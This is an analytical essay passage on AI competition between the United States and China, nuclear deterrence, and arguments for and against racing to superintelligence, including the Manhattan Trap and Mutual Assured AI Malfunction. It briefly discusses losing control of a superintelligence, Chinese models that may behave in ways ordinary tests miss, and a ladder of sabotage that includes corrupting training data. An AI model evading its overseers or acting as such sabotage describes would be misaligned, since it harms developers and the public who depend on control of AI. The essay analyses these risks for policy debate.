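A state may take dangerous steps merely because it believes its forces are vulnerable, as Boulanin's volume warned. Geist and Lohn wrote that a tracking system that nearly works might even be more dangerous than one that works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies to Fearon that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

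Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike outside a crisis, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike. The only remedy he sees is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. The disagreement is mainly about timing. B can probably protect its submarines in the long run, but in the months after A announces a breakthrough, B may not know whether it needs to. Participants in RAND's workshops thought that the riskiest period would be just after AI makes something new possible.

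Cold War history offers some support for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union did not start a war to save its submarines. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads on land, so it was never close to being disarmed.

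Russia's more recent behaviour shows how fear of a first strike can change a country's arsenal without leading to war. Around 2000, according to Geist and Lohn, Russia's leaders expected mobile missiles to keep their arsenal safe. Later they began to doubt this and invested again in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which Russia would probably have to launch during an attack to keep it from being destroyed. Fear of American tracking may not have been the only reason, since O'Brien thinks Russia's new weapons are mainly meant to get past missile defences. Either way, Russia moved towards a posture that makes a false alarm more dangerous, and did so before any AI could reliably find its launchers.

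### Which arsenals are most exposed?

An arsenal's vulnerability depends on who is searching for it as well as on what the state has to hide. Vaddi thinks the United States is probably far ahead of other countries at finding submarines and other hidden forces. Its rivals therefore have the most to fear. North Korea, the smallest of them, has few weapons and little territory in which to hide them, and its weapons would be the easiest to destroy before launch or intercept afterwards. Even so, Fearon considers its nuclear forces enough to make it quite secure against invasion, because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying them all.

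China and Russia have far more weapons and much larger territories than North Korea. They also depend heavily on mobile missiles, though Pimpale notes that the radar satellites he proposes for finding submarines could also look for missile trucks. Both countries generally keep their submarines closer to home, where their ships and underwater sensors can protect them. Geist and Lohn describe how American efforts against a smaller state can still alarm China and Russia, because a system that can find North Korea's launchers might one day find theirs.

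Britain would have the smallest margin of safety if the oceans became transparent. It normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would leave it a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, compared with 65 per cent for B's ten. At present its most likely enemy, Russia, is probably much worse at hunting submarines than the United States.

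The United States is the least exposed because it has quiet submarines, direct access to two oceans, and both bombers and missile silos. But it plans to depend on its next class of submarines for decades. McGuire would still build them, while preparing for the possibility that they won't stay hidden. Vaddi is less worried, but thinks even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

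## Does American primacy depend on leading in AI?

The United States could keep its nuclear forces safe and still lose its place as the most powerful state. Many American officials think AI will determine whether that happens, but they rarely explain how. They could be relying on any of three arguments: that AI raises productivity, that it speeds up its own development, or that superintelligence would let a country defeat every rival. Evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

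### Three arguments for staying ahead

The productivity argument starts from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which found uses in nearly every industry and army. A state that uses AI well can become richer and buy more military power, and it can also use AI to improve its forces directly. The gains come slowly but add up. If two economies start out equal and grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year, the faster one is about a fifth larger after 20 years and over 60 per cent larger after 50.

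The precedent usually cited is the Industrial Revolution. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, reports that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. This is good evidence that a major new technology can change who holds power, but much weaker evidence that a country has to invent the technology to gain power from it. The figures are for Europe as a whole, and most European countries adopted machinery that the British had developed first.

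The compounding argument is that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Suppose states A and B are equally good at research, but B is six months behind. When A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster, B needs another six months to reach the same point. In that time A makes five years of progress at the old pace, so B's six-month lag now represents ten times as much progress as before. According to a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects this effect to produce vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI.

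Aschenbrenner is also the best-known advocate of the superintelligence argument. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough.

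However, the coalition had not only better designs but also finished weapons and people trained to use them, which take time to produce even if the designs come quickly. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade. His answer depends on a forecast about robots as well as the one about superintelligence.

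Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of advantage AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel those deterrents too, leaving rivals at the winner's mercy. The Gulf War supports the idea of subnuclear dominance but can't show that a strategic monopoly is possible.

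Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence and brought a very sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep pace with a gradual improvement. The table adds the premises that the other two arguments need.

| Argument | What has to be true | What the United States would lose if China led |
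|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI makes a large difference to growth or military strength, and the country that leads in AI also uses it better than others do | Wealth and influence, over decades |
| Compounding | AI makes research much faster, shortages of chips or electricity don't hold it back, and rivals can't copy the results | Its chance of catching up in AI, perhaps within a few years |
| Superintelligence | The leap is sudden, it defeats nuclear retaliation, rivals can't stop it in time, and people stay in control of the AI | Possibly its independence |

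The compounding argument is only about who leads in AI, so anyone who uses it to defend American primacy also needs one of the other two arguments. Aschenbrenner writes that an American lead in weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft is highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because strengths elsewhere can make up for falling behind. His case therefore depends on superintelligence being different, which requires it to defeat nuclear retaliation. Fearon and others have given good reasons to doubt that it could.

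### How the idea entered American policy

Putin's 2017 remark made the idea famous, but Americans were already arguing for a national effort. Horowitz cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who wanted a national AI strategy like the country's Cold War strategy for space. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. The commission warned in its final report, in 2021, that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. It was concerned with the whole economy and the armed forces, so it relied mainly on the productivity argument.

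The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, went much further in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners may have read Aschenbrenner's essays, which had come out five months earlier. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the view that the US should race to AGI was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

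The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the plan's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the administration's aim of "global AI dominance". In September 2026, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has also described AI as a contest. In November 2025, it told Congress that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). *Two Loops* (March 2026), a USCC research paper, described a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

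American policy on chip exports has been less consistent than the slogans. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened its controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Then in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, an article from Syria's state news agency, SANA, reports that the new rules require foreign data centres serving companies from China and some other countries to identify the final users. The rules also require additional licences for shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil.

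A government that believed it would lose its independence by coming second in AI would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips. Most of what American leaders have done makes more sense if they see AI as a very important industry in which they want to stay ahead while still making money, even if they use the language of the superintelligence argument.

### The two countries in late 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from American bodies that look for threats from China. The main source is the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* summarises its findings on chips. Two days later, the chairmen of two House committees released a joint report on Chinese AI models, which the House Select Committee on China announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*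 (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ahead | Close behind: two downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests |
| Chips | Designs the most advanced AI processors, but depends on Taiwan to make them | Huawei and Cambricon are behind Nvidia and AMD |
| Computing capacity | Significantly more, according to the USCC | Less, though its companies have also used Nvidia chips abroad |
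| Power supply | Capacity was roughly flat in the decade to 2024 | In the same decade, added about as much capacity as the United States has in total |
| Adoption | Businesses use AI widely, including Chinese models | Companies use cheap open models in factories, logistics and robotics |

China's clearest weakness is chips. According to SANA, the USCC found that China still has bottlenecks in making the most advanced processors, memory and chipmaking equipment, and in replacing the software used with Nvidia's chips. The advantage is only partly American, because the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and much of the best memory comes from South Korea. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. If that still held, China would need to spend $2 billion to $3 billion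 to match each $1 billion of American chips, which is expensive but possible for a government that thinks its future depends on it.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to have a reliable count of the chips that reach China despite the controls. Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Arab 48's *تقرير أميركي* (2026). *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary, values the chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, but it is weaker evidence than Reuters' review. Even $10 billion is only a tenth of what Aschenbrenner expected a single leading training cluster to cost within a few years. Smuggling on this scale can keep Chinese laboratories in the contest but probably isn't enough for them to win it.

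China has the advantage in electricity supply. Aschenbrenner expected electricity, rather than chips, to limit the largest clusters, and estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts. American projects can wait years for permits, while China builds quickly. But the USCC's findings suggest that China is still short of chips, and spare electricity is of little use without them. Aschenbrenner also thought the United States could meet its needs with natural gas. The power figures in the table are his and are now more than two years old.

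The evidence on adoption is the weakest. The House report finds that Chinese models are already common across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, but adds that much of this use is hard to track. This doesn't show that Chinese businesses use AI better than American ones. The evidence on the Chinese military is a little more detailed. SANA reports that its 2026 exercises included AI that recognises targets and divides them among weapons, and software to support commanders' decisions. These exercises show what the military wants to do and has begun to practise, but not how well it would work in a war.

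### Does it matter who invents it?

Horowitz thinks the main danger for the United States is that it could invent the best AI and then fail to reorganise its forces to use it, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it led the world in battleship warfare, it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval war. Horowitz has since called technological leadership less than half the battle for military power.

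Horowitz bases this on what he calls adoption capacity theory, in which how fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change. If commercial companies develop most of the useful AI, and armies can use much the same software, then many countries will be able to afford it and the inventor's lead will be short. If the best military AI comes from secret defence research, or needs more computing power than most states can buy, the richest countries will pull further ahead. The evidence in 2026 is mixed. Anyone can download a good Chinese model, but training the best models takes more chips than most states could buy.

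The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. He thinks that how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology matters more in the long run than whether it was first to invent it. Katzke and Futerman cite his work with Allan Dafoe on electricity to support the point that other states will probably be able to keep up militarily if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

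This objection makes it less urgent to invent the next model first, but it doesn't show that American primacy is safe. If the use of AI matters most, China's factories may be a greater advantage than America's laboratories. *Two Loops* argues that Chinese open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap models make it easier to put AI into factories and robots. It warns that this could give China advantages that competitors would struggle to copy, even if their models scored higher on tests.

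The House report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and it worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. But if Ding is right, an American factory that becomes more productive with a Chinese model adds to American strength, so Chinese models could both strengthen the United States and make it dependent. The risk of dependence should be smaller for a model that a company has downloaded and can keep running than for a service that a Chinese supplier could switch off. Keeping a copy wouldn't solve another problem the report warns about, which is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

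### Copying the leader

A lead lasts only if others can't copy it. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The House report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Capabilities can be extracted by asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. This doesn't require stealing a laboratory's algorithms or the model itself, so the finding only partly confirms the prediction.

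A company that learns from an American model's answers needs an American model to learn from, so it can follow American companies closely but will find it hard to overtake them. If the House committees are right about how much China depends on this method, that dependence is a reason to think China is unlikely to take the lead soon. A stolen model would be more dangerous. Aschenbrenner fears that China could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own rapid cycle of improvement, and get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

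*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a historical comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. So a lead can survive espionage for a few years, which on Aschenbrenner's view would be more than enough. But the United States did not dominate the world in those four years, and the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe. One reason is that America had invented the bomb but did not yet have enough of them.

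A country that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips could become the currency of economic power, because AI turns capital into labour. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, it can run about ten times as many artificial workers. This is the best answer to the claim that imitation makes an American lead worthless, and it fits the comparison above, in which the United States is much further ahead in computing capacity than in models. The argument also makes export controls more important than keeping the models secret.

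### Is China in the race?

China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The USCC reports that China's armed forces are trying to get Nvidia chips for what they call "intelligent warfare", the use of AI in weapons, command and supply.

Rendall and colleagues make the narrower claim that China doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China talks or behaves in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The open models also support their view, because a state that wanted a monopoly on the most powerful technology in history would have little reason to let its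 companies give away their models. The House committees think China does this to make other countries dependent on it, which would be a plan to win markets and influence.

None of this rules out a secret Chinese programme, and Aschenbrenner expects China to join the race once its leaders realise what AGI could do. Rendall and colleagues think China might also join because Americans keep insisting that the race has begun. Their evidence is therefore a better guide to China in 2026 than to what it will do later.

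### Could a small lead still grow?

Anyone who believes the compounding argument can accept most of this history and still disagree with the conclusion, because AI, unlike the electric motor, might be able to design better versions of itself. If AI can do AI research, the leader only needs to use it in a few laboratories and doesn't have to spread it through thousands of factories first. Slow adoption elsewhere would then do little to hold the leader back.

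Rendall and colleagues write that we are arguably seeing the early stages of AI speeding up its own development, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey shows that many experts take the idea seriously, but their answers are guesses about something that hasn't happened.

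Heavy use of coding agents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If writing code took up half of a research project and AI did it instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly, including choosing experiments, and the remaining 10 per cent could not take longer than before. Many experiments also have to wait for chips. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

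On AISI's cyber tests, Chinese models are taking less time to catch up with American ones than they did for most of 2025. We would expect the delay to keep growing if American laboratories were improving too fast for anyone to copy. This is only one kind of task, and the next delay may be longer, but so far copying seems to have kept up with any compounding in American progress.

Aschenbrenner's forecasting record is of limited help in judging his argument. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment on a personal blog, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that he didn't expect export controls to loosen. His most important claim, that the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short, remains untested.

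### Who gains from each account?

Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Aalborg University, which assigns the essays as course reading, says the fund manages over $1.5 billion. He gains if investors adopt his view of AI, although someone who sincerely held that view might well start such a fund. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would also help Meta against its Chinese competitors.

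Chip companies have the opposite interest on exports. Nvidia complains that export controls have in effect closed China's AI data-centre market to it, and it would benefit if Americans worried less about Chinese AI. The USCC has no product to sell, but Congress created it to look for national-security problems in trade with China, so it is likely to find some. Rendall and colleagues compare the tech industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They also have an interest, since they want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, which is easier to recommend if China isn't racing. Their account also suits the Chinese government.

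These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, and they matter most where outsiders can't check. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, but very few people can tell how close a private laboratory is to automating its own research, and most of them work for the companies that would benefit if people believed their claims.

### Losing primacy and losing security

Aschenbrenner writes that Americans and their allies owe their peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence. If the superintelligence argument is right, this is close to literally true, because a China with a strategic monopoly could dictate terms. If the productivity argument is right, it is much less true. If China led for 30 years, the United States would have less influence over trade and technical standards and would find it harder to fight near China's coast, but its submarines would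 still deter an attack on American territory. Britain lost its primacy to the United States in the first half of the twentieth century but kept its independence, although it was lucky that its successor was a friendly democracy.

The United States could also keep its primacy and still become less secure. Contributors to Perry World House's collection disagree about whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. Aschenbrenner also worries about the spread of destructive power, and gives the example of North Korea using stolen AI to develop biological weapons. In that case, an American lead over China would offer little protection, and could increase the danger if a rush to stay ahead left the models badly guarded.

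America's allies are in a different position because some of them, most clearly Taiwan, depend on its ability to fight far from home. The USCC reported in November 2026 that China's armed forces were still progressing steadily towards being ready to invade the island in 2027, according to Gertz in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. If the United States became too weak to help, Taiwan could lose its security long before any American city was in danger. The United States would also risk losing the factories that make its most advanced AI chips.

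## Would winning an AI race prevent nuclear war or invite it?

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually argue that it would help avoid war as well as keep the United States ahead. Their critics reply that a large enough lead could cause a war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the lead became permanent.

### The case for a clear lead

The argument for leading the AI race has three parts. A rival that knows it would lose a war has no reason to start one. A country that is comfortably ahead can slow down to make its AI safe without losing its lead, and can set standards that others have to follow. And a rival that never gets the most powerful AI can't use it to threaten anyone.

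Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Washington would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a similar view in 2024. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

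A lead in AI adds little to deterrence between states that can already destroy each other. It could do more to prevent a conventional attack, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because few people are sure that the United States would risk nuclear war for the island.

The argument about safety depends on how long the lead is. If the American lead over China is only the four to seven months seen on AISI's cyber tests, a six-month pause to test new models might use it all up. The leader also has to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

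The Baruch Plan is a fairly close historical test of whether the country leading in a technology can set the rules for it. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a RAND study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. On the same account, the two superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only after each had become vulnerable to the other. The American monopoly was not enough to get the plan accepted, but the plan also failed for other reasons, including secrecy and American domestic politics, so it doesn't prove that leaders can never set standards.

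In her chapter of Perry World House's collection, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster AI race regardless of who wins. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when each state is guessing what the other can do and could easily guess wrong. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict each other's behaviour.

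Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. He says companies already do. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy. Kreps's argument depends on a race that is both fast and open, but the states most eager to win would have the most reason to keep their work secret.

Even if the open race Kreps wants came about, it would prevent only wars that start from a misjudgement, because two states can know everything about each other's AI and still have a reason to fight.

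### Why a state might fight now rather than wait

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that will soon be much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise.

Suppose A and B are again quarrelling over their island, which is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. B values each year at 0.9 times the year before, so holding the island for ever is worth 10 to it today. If B fights this year, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the island for good. From next year, A's progress in AI will cut that chance to 20 per cent. War costs B 1 whether it wins or loses. (These numbers are invented too.) B can work out its options as follows:

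1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
2. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. From then on, A can keep B from fighting by offering it a share worth 1.
3. In the best peaceful deal, A gives B the whole island this year, which is worth 1, and next year cuts B's share to the minimum, which is worth 0.9 × 1 today. The total is 1.9.

B does better by fighting, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting equal split. If A also loses 1 by fighting, each side can expect 4 from war, compared with 5 from dividing the island equally for ever. A may be sincere when it offers an equal split, but next year it will be able to take most of B's half, and B will be too weak to stop it.

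### What nuclear weapons change

The table varies the cost of war and the value of what B could lose. The chances of winning stay the same.

| Situation | Value to B of fighting now | Best peaceful deal | What B should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 1, and the island is worth 1 a year | 4 | 1.9 | Fight |
| War costs 100, because it would be nuclear | −95 | 1 | Keep the peace |
| War costs 100, but B could lose something worth 100 a year | 400 | 190 | Fight |

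When war would mean a loss of 100, B would be better off giving A the island and getting nothing in return, a payoff of 0, than fighting over it. B is in this position if it is sure that its submarines will survive anything A's AI can do. B may lose influence and perhaps the island, but A can't safely threaten its existence.

B's position changes if it expects AI to remove its ability to retaliate. A could then attack B with little harm to itself, so B would have no reason to trust any promise A made. B would be defending its independence, possibly in the last year it could. It might then risk a nuclear war that would have made no sense over an island. The danger of preventive war therefore depends mainly on whether leaders expect AI to defeat nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to do so, but leaders could act on that expectation even if it is wrong, as Karl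 Mueller warns in Perry World House's collection.

The model also assumes that an attack has a good chance of stopping A. With the numbers in the last row, B would need at least a 29 per cent chance of success to prefer fighting to the peaceful deal. B could also choose a limited attack instead of full-scale war. If a cyberattack on A's data centres had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war with a loss of 100, the expected loss from that war would be only 1. A limited attack is therefore more tempting than the table implies, if it works.

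States have thought seriously about preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Both proposals were to strike before the other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so leaders would presumably be even more reluctant to attack a country that already could. But neither the Soviet Union nor China threatened to make the United States defenceless, as a rival with superintelligent AI might.

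One solution would be for A to make a promise that it couldn't break later. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest enforcing such promises through AI chips, with a processor on each that can prove how the chip has been used or block forbidden uses. They distinguish two promises. A could guarantee the balance of power, for instance by limiting the computing it uses to train models or by sharing its best models. Or it could guarantee only B's sovereignty, by promising not to develop anything that would undermine B's nuclear deterrent.

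A would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty, because it could then keep most of its lead. B might refuse, because by the time someone invented a weapon the agreement didn't cover, B would be too weak to insist on a new agreement. The negotiations meant to solve the commitment problem would therefore run into the same problem. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative, and neither is available today.

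### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* builds on the same logic. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the view of advocates of racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to stop it.

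A US superintelligence project could avoid a Chinese attack in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but huge data centres use a lot of electricity and are easy to see from space. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

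Espionage creates a similar dilemma. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the results, but if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

A large lead gives the rival a reason to attack, while a small one puts both sides under pressure to cut corners. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

Even if the United States won the race without a war, it could lose control of the superintelligence, because a leap in capability sudden enough to make superintelligence decisive would also be the hardest to control. The few people who did control it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, and could end American democracy.

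Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. The table uses their illustrative numbers to show how much one state gains in each case.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. That threshold is low, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and each gets 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back.

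This choice of numbers is the weakest step in the argument. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that winning alone would be bad for the winner, but a leader would disagree if he believed that his engineers could control superintelligence and that China would not dare to attack. RAND researchers who modelled the race in 2025 expected incentives to favour acceleration until states had ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Katzke and Futerman agree with them about what could end a race, but are more confident that rational leaders already have enough reason to hold back.

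Fear of a rival can also lead a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build it with equally bad results. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, despite believing that this put the future of humanity at a 10 per cent risk.

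The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Someone who wants the United States to lead in AI because it makes factories more productive can accept all of it without changing their position.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals would try to stop one state from winning, but they hope that this will keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state knows this, none will try, and superintelligence will arrive later and more safely.

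A state could use several kinds of sabotage, each more serious than the last:

1. It spies on a rival's laboratory, for instance by breaking into the phones or office messages of the people who work there.
2. It secretly damages the project, by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centre or the power station that supplies it.
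5. It threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

The scheme works only if states can tell what their rivals are building, can disable it in time, and are willing to do so. Their rivals also have to believe this and not respond with something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues think these conditions already largely hold, because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to protect. A buried data centre, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

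They think states need to maintain the arrangement by making clear in advance how they would respond, keeping large data centres away from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They also think states should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it is fairly obvious that one has happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, and its only evidence may be that a data centre is unusually busy. The rival can say it is training a model to design medicines, and this may be true. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think automated research could fit ten years of AI development into one, which would leave a state less time to decide.

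Secrecy also undermines deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice. But a state that mistakes an attack for a software bug won't be deterred by it. To make its threat credible, the attacker has to reveal what it can do, and the rival can then fix the weakness. It could be worse if a state mistook an ordinary fault for sabotage during a crisis and retaliated for an attack that never took place.

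It is also unclear whether sabotage would achieve much. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, but Stuxnet did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A laboratory that kept copies of its model could restart after a cyberattack, so the attacker would have to keep attacking or move on to bombing. Rendall and colleagues cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

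Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. If they are right, the threat to bomb a data centre isn't very believable, and MAIM amounts to spying and hacking that would slow a determined state without stopping it. But if either country would go to war over this, MAIM could start a war, though it is meant to prevent one.

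Aarne and Petrie describe a milder version that involves no attack. Each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the licences that the chips need to run. They don't expect states to use this veto often, but a state falling behind could use the threat of it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The chips would need to be so secure that no state could escape the veto, and the leading state would have to agree to the arrangement while it was still ahead.

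### Three ways to lose

In an October 2026 article, Rendall and colleagues oppose a race on broader grounds than Katzke and Futerman do. They see risks that a rival will overtake the United States, that the race will lead to war, and that people will lose control of AI.

They point out that at most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. This objection is weak by itself, because a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. It is stronger if, as they believe, China isn't yet racing to superintelligence and American behaviour would push it to start. The argument therefore depends on whether they are right about Chinese intentions.

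They argue that a race could lead to war in several ways. It would encourage states to automate more of their forces, perhaps including nuclear launch. It would also make military strength harder to judge, and a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. Finally, a state might go to war because it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

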